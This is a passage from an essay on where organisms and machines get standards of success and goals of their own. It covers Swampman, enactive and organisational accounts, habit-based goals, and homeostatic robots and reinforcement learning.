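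Dretske argues in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an animal can acquire a standard of success through learning. Suppose a jay has an inner state that occurs when it sees a monarch butterfly. The jay eats one and gets sick, and from then on the state makes it turn away from monarchs. The state now controls the bird's movements *because* of what it indicates, so indicating monarchs has become its function within the jay's own life. If the jay later turns away from a harmless butterfly with similar wings, it is mistaken by a standard it acquired itself. But the jay could learn to avoid monarchs only because getting sick already counted as a bad result, a standard it had not learned.

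### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined standing beside a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that this *Swampman* has thoughts, because it has never seen or learned anything.

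Davidson's Swampman example, though not about natural selection, raises a difficulty for accounts that base success and failure on selection. Swampman has no ancestors, so his heart has no selected-effect function. On these accounts, his heart wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped, and he wouldn't have failed if he reached for a cup and closed his fingers on air.

Millikan accepts such consequences. She compares her definition to the chemist's definition of water, which describes what water is rather than what people mean by the word. A liquid that only looked like water would not be water, and on her view a thing that only looks like a heart may not have a heart's function. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about biological functions, since biologists never encounter a creature like Swampman, but it is less convincing as an account of whose standard applies. Swampman's throat would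 be as dry as Davidson's, and he would reach again, a little further, just as Davidson would, so it is hard to believe that going without water would be bad for only one of them. On Dretske's view, Swampman could at least begin to acquire standards as soon as he learned something.

The historical view can apply to artefacts, including those engineers build now. Millikan points out that manufacturers keep copying household tools because of what earlier ones did. A can opener is for opening cans partly because earlier models opened them and sold well. By the same reasoning, a cleaning robot's return to its charger already has a selected-effect function. A history of selection is therefore a poor basis for saying that a goal is something's own, since few people would say that a can opener has a goal of its own. A defender might reply that the can opener's history depends on what customers wanted,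 but would then need to explain why that matters if selection creates the standard.

### Metabolism and need

An animal that can't find water has failed at something, whereas a river that runs dry has not. Froese (2023) uses this contrast in *Irruption Theory* to introduce the *enactive* approach, which explains minds through what living things do to keep themselves alive. The animal's failure seems to be its own because the lack of water damages its body and matters from its own point of view. On this approach, the standard of success comes from the animal's present condition, regardless of what its ancestors did.

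The approach owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who began with metabolism in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts because its matter stays where it is, whereas an organism lasts only as long as it keeps replacing its matter. Jonas calls this a *needful freedom*, because the organism doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter but always needs more. Its continued existence therefore depends on what it does. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, also take from Jonas a contrast with artefacts. People decide what counts as the same clock, but an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

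The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more technical description in the 1970s. They called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if its processes make the components that keep those processes going. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce a membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough to react. Maturana thought this description made it unnecessary to talk about purposes in biology.

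In *Life after Kant* (2002), Andreas Weber and Varela drew the opposite conclusion, that nature really does contain purposes. Immanuel Kant had observed that the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another. Nahas explains in *Organisms as Agents* (2025) that Kant used this to distinguish an organism's *intrinsic* purposiveness from that of a knife, which gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it. Kant thought that people had to judge organisms as having purposes of their own but couldn't know that nature really contained purposes. Weber and Varela disagreed, arguing that a system that has to keep producing itself has a point of view from which things are good or bad for it.

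### Surviving and responding in time

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a gap in this argument. A system either keeps producing itself or it doesn't, so self-production alone distinguishes only between alive and dead. It doesn't explain how things can be getting worse for a living organism, or how the organism could respond to that.

A system's *viability* is the range of internal states within which it continues to exist. The system is *precarious* if it would fall apart without its own activity. Di Paolo adds *adaptivity*, the ability to tell whether a change is moving the system towards or away from the edge of its viable range, and to counteract changes that move it towards the edge.

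An invented example shows the difference. A system has an energy level between 0 and 1, and it stops existing if the level reaches 0. It starts at 1, loses 0.1 at each step and gains 0.4 from a meal. If food happens to drift past every four steps, the level falls to 0.6 before each meal and returns to 1 after it, so the system can survive forever without responding to its own condition.

Suppose that no food drifts past and the nearest meal is three steps away. One system never searches. Another sets off when its energy falls to 0.4. A third uses its latest energy loss to calculate how many steps it has left, and sets off when that number falls to four. The table shows what happens to each system on a normal day and on a cold day, when each step lowers its energy by 0.2.

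| System | Normal day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|
| Never searches | Ends at step 10 | Ends at step 5 |
| Searches at 0.4 | Sets off at step 6 and eats at step 9, with 0.1 left | Sets off at step 3 and ends at step 5, one step short of the food |
| Searches when four steps remain | Sets off at step 6 and eats at step 9, with 0.1 left | Sets off at step 1 and eats at step 4, with 0.2 left |

The two searching systems behave identically until the weather changes. Only the last system responds to whether its energy is rising or falling, which is closest to what Di Paolo means by adaptivity.

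But a programmer could write all three systems in a few lines of code. If the number called "energy" reached 0, nothing would fall apart, and the programmer could just as easily have made the system end at 1. The program responds to a trend without being precarious, so it has a form of error sensitivity but no need of its own. The river has neither, while Di Paolo's organism is supposed to have both, and its need makes the trend bad.

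### What a heart contributes now

If the standard comes from the present, the parts of a body should get their functions from the present too. The simplest proposal is that a part's function is whatever it does that improves the organism's chances of survival. Mossio and colleagues object that this counts too many effects as functions, because almost any effect would be useful in some situation. The noise a heart makes, for example, can help a doctor diagnose a problem with it.

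Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard made a more demanding proposal in 2002. Barandiaran and Rama summarise it in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on it to do so, and it depends on them. The same dependence determines how well the heart must pump, so a heart that beats too slowly for the body's present needs is failing.

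Mossio and colleagues turned this into a definition. A part has an *organisational function* if it helps to maintain the system, the system produces and maintains it, and different parts make different contributions. As in Wright's definition, what a part does helps explain why it is there, but the explanation doesn't appeal to ancestors. A heart is there today partly because it pumped yesterday, and Swampman's heart would have a function after its first few beats.

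Reproduction is harder to explain, because producing sperm does nothing to keep a man alive. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) addresses this by treating parents and offspring as parts of one organisation that maintains itself across generations. Critics reply that this makes function depend on ancestry again, since a man's reproductive organs would get their function from what his parents' organs did.

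### Three conditions for agency

Having a working heart isn't the same as acting. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed three conditions a system must meet to be an agent.

- *Individuality*: the system itself, and not an observer, determines where it ends and its surroundings begin.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system changes how it interacts with its surroundings, at least some of the time, and isn't only subject to outside forces.
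- *Normativity*: it regulates those interactions according to a norm that comes from the system, so it can succeed or fail.

A gas in a bottle fails the individuality condition, because only the bottle holds it together. A kitten whose mother pulls it close to keep it warm is an individual, and its own body determines which temperatures are good for it, but it is the mother who acts. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body but aren't directed at anything. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

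The asymmetry condition is the least obvious. It requires an agent to change, for a limited time, some condition that governs how it and its surroundings affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the agent and E for the state of its surroundings. Two equations, dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), describe how each affects the other, and they treat both sides alike. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, Δp = H(S), which holds only for a limited time. Here p is one of the conditions on which the first two equations depend, and the agent's own state changes it. The agent doesn't have to supply the energy for its movements, since a gliding bird uses the wind. It also doesn't have to have the greater influence at every moment. Someone diving off a cliff falls under gravity in almost the same way as someone who slipped, but the diver's muscles changed one of these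 conditions when she jumped.

To meet the individuality and normativity conditions, a system must be a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down on its own. Things are good for the system if they keep this network going and bad if they break it up. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the processes could be patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices rather than chemical reactions, so being alive is enough for agency but may not be necessary.

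These conditions address ownership and the standard of success, but they don't determine exactly what the bacterium's goal is. A bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient might have the goal of getting more sugar, more energy or just a stronger signal from its detectors, and any of these would help it stay alive.

### Flames and storms again

Flames and storms also keep themselves going. A candle flame's heat vaporises the wax that feeds it and creates the draught that brings it oxygen. Garson used this example against Okrent and makes a similar objection to the organisational account. Mossio and colleagues can reply that a flame, unlike a body with its heart and lungs, doesn't make distinct parts with distinct jobs.

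However, how many parts a thing has may depend on who is describing it. A candle flame melts a hollow in the top of the candle, the hollow holds liquid wax, and the wax feeds the flame. Someone could call the hollow a part with a function, and critics of the organisational account argue that a candle flame, described in enough detail, passes the account's test.

Rider, in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, argues that these counterexamples don't count against the theory because it is a deliberately simplified model, not a definition of life. Biologists should therefore judge it by how well it guides their experiments. Rider may be right about the theory's place in biology, but his defense doesn't help explain ownership. If the frog has a standard of its own only because a certain model of frogs is useful, its goals depend on what is useful to an interpreter, much as Dennett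 said.

Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity offers another reply. A flame may recover after someone blows on it, but it doesn't detect that it is getting weaker and look for more wax. It is hard, though, to say what counts as detecting. According to Froese, computer models of artificial chemistry have produced adaptive behaviour without a separate mechanism for monitoring the system's condition. If no such mechanism is needed, the difference between a flame and a bacterium may be one of degree. Defenders could accept this and say that a flame has a standard of its own, but only to a very slight degree. That is less strange than it sounds, as long as having a standard isn't the same as having a goal and nobody claims that a flame feels anything.

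### Dying for others and choosing a cup

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies, and people smoke for years knowing that it harms them. If an organism's standard of success is its own survival, the bee and the salmon fail by doing what is normal for their species, and reaching for a cigarette can't count as a success for the smoker.

Saborido and colleagues can say that the salmon contributes to an organisation that includes its offspring, and they could say something similar about the bee and its colony. But someone who dies to save a stranger preserves neither herself nor her family line. Froese reports the worry that norms based on self-production leave too little room for concern for others. Nahas suggests a broader standard, on which an agent pursues a *way of life* that holds its many activities together. Dying after spawning is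 part of the salmon's way of life, and a person's way of life can include caring about strangers. This standard fits the cases better but loses some of the appeal of survival, because there are clear physical facts about whether an animal is alive, whereas observers can disagree about what belongs to its way of life.

Smoking needs a different answer because the habit harms the smoker's body. Barandiaran and Rama argue that habits have their own conditions for survival, since each repetition strengthens the brain pathways that produce the next one. A cigarette could then serve the habit while damaging the lungs. This allows for conflict within one person, but it also means that her body's needs are no longer the only source of her standards.

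When a person reaches for a drink, she has a more specific aim than survival, even if all she wants is to stay alive. If she reaches for a blue cup of water, knocks it over, and picks up the glass of water beside it instead, her body gets what it needs, but she has missed what she was reaching for. Rider says that, on the organisational theory, the norm of each function comes under the general norm of continuing to exist. That norm explains why it matters that she drinks, but not why she reached for the blue cup. To explain that, we need to know what was guiding her hand, as with the plankton and the light. Organisational accounts are therefore better at explaining why an agent has goals at all than which goals it has.

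### From persisting to having to persist

The most basic objection to the organisational account is that it derives a claim about what ought to happen from a fact about what does happen. A frog must eat to stay alive, but an ice cube must also stay cold to stay frozen, and nobody thinks a melting ice cube has failed. Saying that the frog *ought* to eat seems to assume that its staying alive is good. Critics have argued that this is a value judgement, which biology can't supply.

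Barandiaran and colleagues reply that the frog differs from an ice cube because its existence is precarious. An ice cube stays frozen because of the freezer, whereas the frog's existence depends on what the frog does. If it doesn't do what it needs to survive, it soon dies and its activity stops. So when we measure the frog's activity by whether it survives, we aren't choosing that outcome just because we like it.

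This is a good reason to treat survival as the frog's own standard, if anything is. But it doesn't quite show that dying is a failure rather than just the end of a process. A sceptic could describe everything the frog does, including how it responds to hunger, without using words like "failure". The historical view has the same problem, because what earlier hearts did doesn't by itself imply that this one should pump.

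The sceptic may suspect that people are projecting their own purposes onto the frog. *Living systems*, a paper that compares the enactive approach with Maturana's, asks why it should be appropriate to talk of purpose in living things when scientists avoid it everywhere else in nature. Okasha points out that biologists and philosophers have often assumed that goals are objective features of organisms. He takes seriously the alternative that people project goals onto organisms, perhaps usefully.

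Defenders only need to show that the frog's own activity makes some outcomes better for it than others, not that it has a duty to live. It is harder to say whether this can be true of a creature that feels nothing. Jonas and Froese both connect need with having a point of view, and the case that starvation is bad *for the frog* is much stronger if the frog feels hunger.

### Would an artefact have to be alive?

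A cleaning robot isn't precarious the way a frog is, because its metal and plastic last even when its battery is flat, and people make its spare parts. Barandiaran and colleagues think that people usually call robots agents only because their parts move as a unit or they perform well by a designer's criteria.

This rules out most current machines, but not artefacts in general. Biologists are trying to make simple cells from non-living chemicals. A cell that produced its own membrane and swam towards its food would meet all three conditions, even though people had made it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and what matters at each stage is how the system is organised. Mossio and colleagues also expected their account could cover artefacts, but left that for later work.

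Barandiaran and colleagues add a condition that could exclude many robots even if they were precarious. If one component regulates the system by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest, they treat that component as an outside constraint. The invented system that always searched when its energy fell to 0.4 is an example. But animals also inherit some of their settings. The human brain keeps the body at about 37 degrees, a temperature no one chooses. A defender can answer that the brain depends on the body it regulates, and that both would die if the setting were badly wrong. The same could be true of a robot if the component that triggered recharging would decay unless the robot recharged in time.

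## How habits and goals can fail by their own standard

If survival is the only standard, a person who reaches for a blue cup, knocks it over and drinks from the glass beside it hasn't failed at anything. In *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, McGann similarly argues that supporters of the enactive approach base purpose on self-production but have not defined goals in a way that covers people's social and cultural activities as well as biological maintenance. One answer is that habits keep themselves going much as a body does, and so have standards that the body's needs don't determine.

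### One habit

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, think that habits form much as a path forms across a field, where walking wears down the grass and the easier route draws more walkers. Each time someone bites her nails, she becomes a little more likely to do it again, and if she stops for long enough, the habit fades. *Bringing Forth Within* compares this with an organism's viability, because a habit also lasts only under certain conditions, such as frequent enough repetition and suitable surroundings.

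These conditions can have little to do with staying alive. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, points out that nail-biting is ordinary human behavior but irrelevant to survival.

A single habit has only a very thin standard, because it can succeed only by happening again. Barandiaran and Rama say it "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". In their view, an agent needs a web of habits that depend on one another, so that exercising one can help or harm the rest. Making tea, for example, depends on being able to walk to the kitchen, fill a kettle and carry a full cup. In 2014, Egbert and Barandiaran had left open whether one habit might be enough for agency.

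### A simulated robot that forms habits

Egbert and Barandiaran built a computer model to show that a pattern of behaviour can sustain itself. The model uses a *sensorimotor space*, in which each point stands for one combination of sensor readings and motor settings. A robot with one light sensor and one motor, for example, has a two-dimensional space, and each dimension runs from 0 to 1. As the simulated robot moves, the program repeats three steps.

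1. *Storing.* It records a *node*, which consists of the robot's current point in the space (p), the direction and speed at which that point is changing (v), and a weight (w) that starts at 0. It adds a node only where existing nodes have little influence, and the node starts to affect the motors 10 units of time later.
2. *Steering.* It changes the motor settings according to a weighted average of the nearby nodes. Each node contributes the motor change recorded in v, which makes the robot repeat what it did before in a similar state. It also contributes a pull towards p, which brings the robot back when it strays from familiar states.
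3. *Strengthening and fading.* Every node steadily loses weight, but gains weight while the robot is close to it.

The program measures closeness as d = 2/(1 + exp(1000r²)), where r is the distance between the node and the robot's current point. d is 1 at the node and almost 0 at a distance of 0.1. The weight changes at the rate dw/dt = −1 + 10d. In the average, the program multiplies each node's closeness by 2/(1 + exp(−0.0025w)), which is 1 for a new node and never exceeds 2. The pull acts only at right angles to v, so it doesn't interfere with the recorded movement. *Corrigendum* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2015) corrects the formula for this pull, which was misprinted in the original paper.

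Under these formulas, a node gains weight only while the robot is within about 0.054 of it. The node can keep its weight if the robot spends a tenth of its time exactly at the node. If the robot stays away for 1,000 units of time, the node's multiplier falls to about 0.15. The node can still steer the robot if no stronger nodes are nearby, because the program takes an average. But as old nodes fade, the program adds new ones, which soon outweigh them.

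In the first experiment, the robot moved along a line with a light on it. For 20 units of time, a separate controller drove it back and forth on one side of the light. When the model took over, the robot kept moving back and forth at about the same speed and distance from the light. Egbert and Barandiaran later moved it back to its starting place, and it soon resumed the same movement.

A second robot had two wheels and two light sensors. The researchers trained it for 100 units of time to approach the light directly, to wiggle as it approached, or to avoid the light. It kept up whichever behaviour it had learned, even though they moved it to a random place every 50 units. The behaviour lasted longer than the nodes from training could have remained effective without further visits, so the movement the nodes produced was also maintaining them.

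Finally, they filled an untrained robot's memory with 5,000 nodes from random walks through the space. The robot settled into a few repeated patterns, such as going round the light in a square with rounded corners. Nobody had specified these patterns or rewarded the robot for them. Some robots with other random nodes formed habits that kept them away from the light.

A habit in the model can break down when the robot's surroundings prevent the robot from performing it, which makes the habit's nodes fade. A habit can also end itself. One robot turned in tight loops that each took it slightly closer to the light, until its sensor readings had changed enough for other nodes to take over.

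The model is good evidence that behaviour can maintain itself without a reward, but it contains nothing much like reaching for a cup and missing. Circling the light has no end point, so the robot can continue or stop but not succeed. When its loops led it into a different habit, the first habit ended, but nothing in the equations makes this a failure rather than a change.

### From habits to goals

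In a 2025 preprint, Barandiaran and Rama try to supply what is missing. They argue that a goal constrains how an agent's habits unfold, rather than being one more habit. They compare a goal to the slope of an elastic surface that a ball is rolling on. The ball's movement also changes the slope, much as acting changes what an agent can do next.

In the theory of dynamical systems, an *attractor* is a state or pattern towards which a system tends from a range of starting points. Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as temporary attractors that disappear once the agent has satisfied them. If every attractor were a goal, wherever the agent ended up would count as its goal, so it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. An agent can also have a goal it can't reach. For example, a migrating bird may still head for a breeding ground that climate change has ruined.

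Goals are also nested, each a means to a more general one. In the paper's example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular highball glass. She needs both the drink and the glass, but she can get the drink in several ways. There is none in the fridge or the pantry, and the nearby shop doesn't have her brand, but she finds it in a café. Each failure rules out one way of getting the drink, but she keeps looking.

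This explains the blue cup better than survival does. If the cup was only one way of getting a drink, the woman failed at one level when she knocked it over and succeeded at the level above when she drank from the glass. If drinking from that cup mattered to her, she would probably stand it up and refill it. So what she does after a miss is evidence of what she was trying to do, as it was for the robot looking for its charger.

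### What has to follow a failure

Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements for behaviour to be goal-directed in the full sense.

- *Initiation*: the goal shapes the behaviour from the start. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking there to find it, but she does bend down to pick it up.
- *Modulated execution*: the agent can correct for disturbances, such as a gust of wind, and can change its approach if something blocks the way.
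- *Meaningful termination*: success or failure makes a difference to what the agent does next.

After a success, the agent should move on, either to the next step towards a larger goal or to a different activity. If it keeps doing the same thing, it is doubtful that it was pursuing the goal at all.

After a failure, an agent may adjust what it did, as a darts player does when her first throw lands too low. It may also try a different method or abandon the goal. Abandoning a goal should affect the agent's other goals in some way. Someone who gives up looking for ginger ale may be annoyed or relieved, and she may settle for iced tea or go home early. If a machine only stops and records that it failed, the failure has not affected anything else it is trying to do.

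Simple repetition is harder to classify. Someone who knocks on a door several times is pursuing a goal, because it often takes more than one knock to get an answer. But a faulty washing machine that runs the same programme over and over is not responding to the result. People can also fail to respond to the result. For example, a soldier in shock may keep pulling the trigger of an empty gun.

An agent doesn't have to go through all of these stages every time. If the woman picks up the cup on her first try, her reach is still goal-directed because she would have corrected it if she had missed. The requirements concern what an agent is disposed to do, so a single performance can't show whether it meets them.

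### Infants who search in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the *A-not-B error*, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants between about 8 and 12 months old. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After this has happened at least three times, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant searches at A again.

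Piaget attributed the error to how infants represent objects. Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who attribute it to how infants move. Reaching towards A several times leaves a motor memory, which competes with a short-term memory of the toy going to B. More trials at A make the error more likely. Infants do better if they stand up for the B trials after sitting for the A trials, and they don't reliably make the error if they only have to look. In a 1978 experiment, infants who had been reaching to their left were moved to the other side of the table. They succeeded on the B trials because B was now on their left.

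In that last result, the infants found the toy by repeating a movement that would have missed it from their original seats. The habit of reaching left succeeded both times, in the sense that the infants repeated it. Only the goal of getting the toy distinguishes the successful reach from the failed one. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the error is a lack of coordination between an infant's habit and her goal, or between looking towards B and reaching towards A.

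Barandiaran and Rama also use the case to show that infants meet their three requirements. Infants correct their reach if the target moves, and they look at other people more just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests they notice that something has gone wrong. The evidence is weakest for what happens after a failure, which matters most to the account. In the usual experiment, the adult starts the next trial, so when an infant searches again, it isn't clear that she is persisting on her own initiative. Barandiaran and Rama found little published research on what infants do immediately after a wrong search, and rely on psychologists who told them that some infants go straight from A to B. Infants who give up have hardly been studied, because researchers usually exclude them.

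### Good habits and bad ones

If the only standard for a habit is whether it continues, a bad habit such as smoking can meet it as well as a good one. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, argue that a habit is bad when it maintains itself at the expense of a person's well-being, by regularly overriding other habits and actions that the situation calls for.

One example is Alice, a professional cellist who climbs mountains in her spare time. If she injures her hand on a climb, she can't rehearse. That climb was bad for her playing, but climbing is a bad habit only if it keeps displacing more appropriate activities. Playing video games likewise becomes a bad habit when it regularly displaces homework, chores and time with friends.

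A bad habit can also be very flexible. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese mention smokers who find ways to light a cigarette on a long flight without getting caught. Such a smoker easily meets Barandiaran and Rama's requirements, since she changes her method when something gets in her way and tries again after a failure. Meeting the requirements can show that she is pursuing a goal, but not that the goal is good for her. Judging that requires looking at the rest of her life.

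This makes the definition less reliable in the worst cases. Suppose an addiction has displaced almost everything a person used to do. It has few habits left to override, so by this measure it might seem to be getting less harmful. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese can reply that the addiction has reduced the range of things that attract her, or that it is damaging her body. Both are good reasons to call it bad, but they go beyond whether her remaining habits fit together. They also admit that they have no settled answer about someone whose wine drinking fits well with her friendships and her sense of who she is, but slowly ruins her health.

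Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe a later simulation that linked a robot's habits to its blood sugar, which the robot could sense. In several trials, the only habits that lasted were those that kept its blood sugar within safe limits, because only a reliable interaction with the environment could become a repeated pattern. This shows how a body's needs can favour some habits over others. But it doesn't explain smoking, and they say that how unhealthy habits emerge needs further work.

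### Whether the circle is vicious

On this account, habits provide a standard, which is that they should continue. This is harmless as a claim about causes, as with the path across the field.

The more serious worry is that whatever the agent does will count as correct. If a failure changes her habits, and the new habits then set the standard, she can never be wrong for long. Barandiaran and Rama partly answer this by locating error in how the parts of an action depend on one another. When someone opens a fridge, closing her hand helps only if her arm has already brought it to the handle. If her arm stops short, the two movements don't fit together, whatever habits she forms afterwards. We can avoid the circularity by judging an action by the goals that were guiding it when it began, rather than those that resulted from it.

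Repetition can't be the only source of a habit's standard. *Mistakes in action* describes nest building and song learning as activities that birds have to practise against a standard of correctness. If every repetition strengthened a young bird's song regardless of how it sounded, practice would only entrench its early mistakes. The bird needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones that doesn't depend on how often it has made them.

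An account based on habits must also explain why the whole network of habits ought to continue. The same question arose about survival, but it is harder to answer here because people sometimes choose to break up their habits. Someone who leaves a religious community may give up her daily routine, her friends and much of her sense of who she is, and think it the best thing she ever did. Barandiaran and Rama allow for this kind of choice when they distinguish goal-directed behaviour from *intentional agency*, the ability to reorganise one's own goals. But if she is right to leave, her choice must succeed by some standard other than preserving the old network.

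### Habits without a living body

Egbert and Barandiaran's robot has no metabolism, and its nodes lose weight only because the program keeps subtracting from a number. The robot resembles the invented system whose "energy" ran down in this respect. But people don't choose how quickly unused habits fade in their brains either, so the fact that a programmer set the robot's rate of fading doesn't settle whether its habits can fail by their own standard.

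If the model's program ran in a physical robot, the robot really would circle a lamp, whereas a simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. The pattern would last only as long as circling kept renewing it. Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, argue that robots need problems of their own, which could come from maintaining a way of life instead of from a living chemistry. In their later simulations, robots that relied on vision formed habits more like one another's than like those of robots that relied on hearing, so a body can shape habits without being alive.

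More depends on an agent's habits when it has a living body. If the simulated robot loses a habit, the computer keeps running and another habit can take its place, but a person who lost all her habits, including those of walking and eating, would soon die without help. Barandiaran and Rama think that habits have standards distinct from the body's, but they don't address how the body's needs carry over into those standards. Their account therefore doesn't strictly require a living body, although it is much easier to see why failure would matter to an agent with one.

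They also propose *pink noise* as a sign of genuine goal-directedness that researchers could look for in any agent's behaviour. Pink noise is a pattern in which slower fluctuations are stronger than faster ones. Ordinary electronic components produce it too, so its presence alone would be weak evidence of a goal.

### The thermostat and the charging robot

The requirement of meaningful termination separates two of the machines that earlier seemed alike.

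| What happens | Thermostat | Robot returning to its charger |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds | It turns the heating off until the room cools | It charges, then goes back to cleaning |
| It fails once | It leaves the heating on | It backs away and tries again |
| It keeps failing | It leaves the heating on | It may vary its approach, repeat it until the battery is flat, or stop and report an error |

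If someone opens a window on a freezing day, the thermostat may leave the heating on all night without the room reaching 20 degrees. It doesn't switch to another method or shut off, and the failure doesn't change how it behaves the next day. The thermostat corrects the temperature under normal conditions, but it doesn't meet the requirement.

The charging robot does better because success leads to another activity. Whether it meets the rest of the requirement depends on its program. If it approaches the charger in exactly the same way each time, it is repeating itself blindly. It is adjusting if it changes its angle, and trying another method if it looks for a second charger. If it only stops and displays an error message, it has recorded a failure without abandoning a goal in Barandiaran and Rama's sense.

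But an engineer could add that too. After several failed attempts, the robot could put off cleaning the far bedroom, stay close to the charger and avoid the thick carpet that drained its battery. Its failure would then change its other goals in a sensible way. Barandiaran and Rama could still deny that the goals were the robot's own, because they present their requirements as necessary and also require a network of habits that keeps itself going. An ordinary cleaning robot has no such network, since its routine for returning to the charger would work just as well after a year without use.

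## Machines built to keep themselves within bounds

Some researchers have tried to build machines that have more at stake than an ordinary cleaning robot. Their model is *homeostasis*, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal states within the limits it needs to survive. A machine that had to act to keep its own states within limits might have something like needs, and its goals could come from those needs rather than a list of tasks.

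The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an early example in the 1940s. His Homeostat had four connected units, each with a needle that the other units could move. If a needle swung too far, its unit changed its settings at random until the needle settled. The machine did nothing else, but it could recover even after Ashby reversed one of its connections.

### A simulated robot with its vision reversed

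Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, gave a similar mechanism a task. He simulated robots that move towards lights under the control of a small neural network. Each unit in the network has a normal range of activity, and its connections change only when its activity goes outside that range. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to find networks that were good at both bringing the robot to one light after another over a long period and keeping their units in range.

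He then swapped left and right in the robot's vision. According to *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), he was recreating in a very simple form an experiment that the psychologist James Taylor reported in 1962. People can adapt to a similar change, and the robot recovered too.

1. With its vision reversed, the robot lost its ability to approach lights.
2. The unfamiliar stimulation pushed some of its units out of their normal range.
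3. Those units' connections began to change, which changed how the robot moved.
4. The changes died down once the units were back in range, and by then the robot was approaching lights again.

Nobody told the robot that left and right had been swapped, and Di Paolo had not selected robots for coping with the swap. The robot's sensitivity to error is more impressive than a thermostat's because the robot changes how it responds instead of repeating the same response.

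But the robot was correcting the activity of its units, not its failure to reach the light. It got back to the light because evolution had favoured networks in which keeping that activity within bounds went together with reaching the light. If its units had settled down while it was circling in the dark, the changes would have stopped. Biologists face a related problem with real nerve cells, which also adjust themselves to keep their average activity moderate. Stolting and Beer (2025), in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, point out that successful behaviour may require more of a circuit than a reasonable level of activity. The simulated robot also doesn't need light, and would go on working if it never found any.

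### Need as a distance

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) express need as a formula. They wanted to connect two theories of animal behaviour. One describes how the body corrects departures from a *set point*, such as a normal temperature. The other, reinforcement learning, describes how an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time, but doesn't explain where the reward comes from. In their model, reward comes from the state of the body.

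They treat each internal variable as one dimension of a space. The animal's present state is a point in that space, and so is its ideal state. *Drive* is the distance between them:

- D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current value of the first variable, h₁* is its set point, and m and n control how quickly drive grows. Reward is the drive before an outcome minus the drive after it.

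Suppose two variables each have a set point of 10, and m and n are both 2, which makes drive the straight-line distance. The same food adds 3 to the first variable in both rows of the table.

| State before | State after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 7) | (9, 7) | 5 | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| (10, 7) | (13, 7) | 3 | 4.24 | −1.24 |

The food is good for the agent in the first row but bad for it in the second, where the agent already has enough of what the food provides. A designer who gave the agent a fixed reward for eating would miss this difference.

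Straight-line distance is too simple for real animals because, if only one variable is low, each unit of food brings the same reward however hungry the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by making n larger than m, with both above 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, for example, one unit of food brings a reward of 7 to an animal that is 4 units short and 3 to an animal that is 2 units short.

Another problem with defining reward as a change in drive is that the changes can cancel out. Suppose one agent takes its drive from 5 straight to 0, while another lets its drive rise to 50 first. Both earn a total of 5, though a real animal might have died at 50. The solution is to discount later rewards. If each step's reward counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, the direct route still earns 5, but the detour earns −45 + (0.9 × 50) = 0. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour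 that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted total of drive lowest.

The model also explains how an animal can act before it needs anything. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In one experiment, researchers injected animals with alcohol after the same signal every day, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the signal without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so the animals had evidently learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned to do the same, because a smaller departure from the set point meant a smaller penalty. Later work has combined the approach with deep neural networks. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, uses this combination to study eating over long periods.

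This theory describes animals, whose bodies regulated their temperature before anyone wrote an equation for it. The set points in a model of an animal can be wrong, because they have to match what the animal's body actually defends. When an engineer uses the same equation to control a machine and enters 10 and 10 as the set points, there are no existing values that those numbers have to match.

### Machines that their own mistakes could harm

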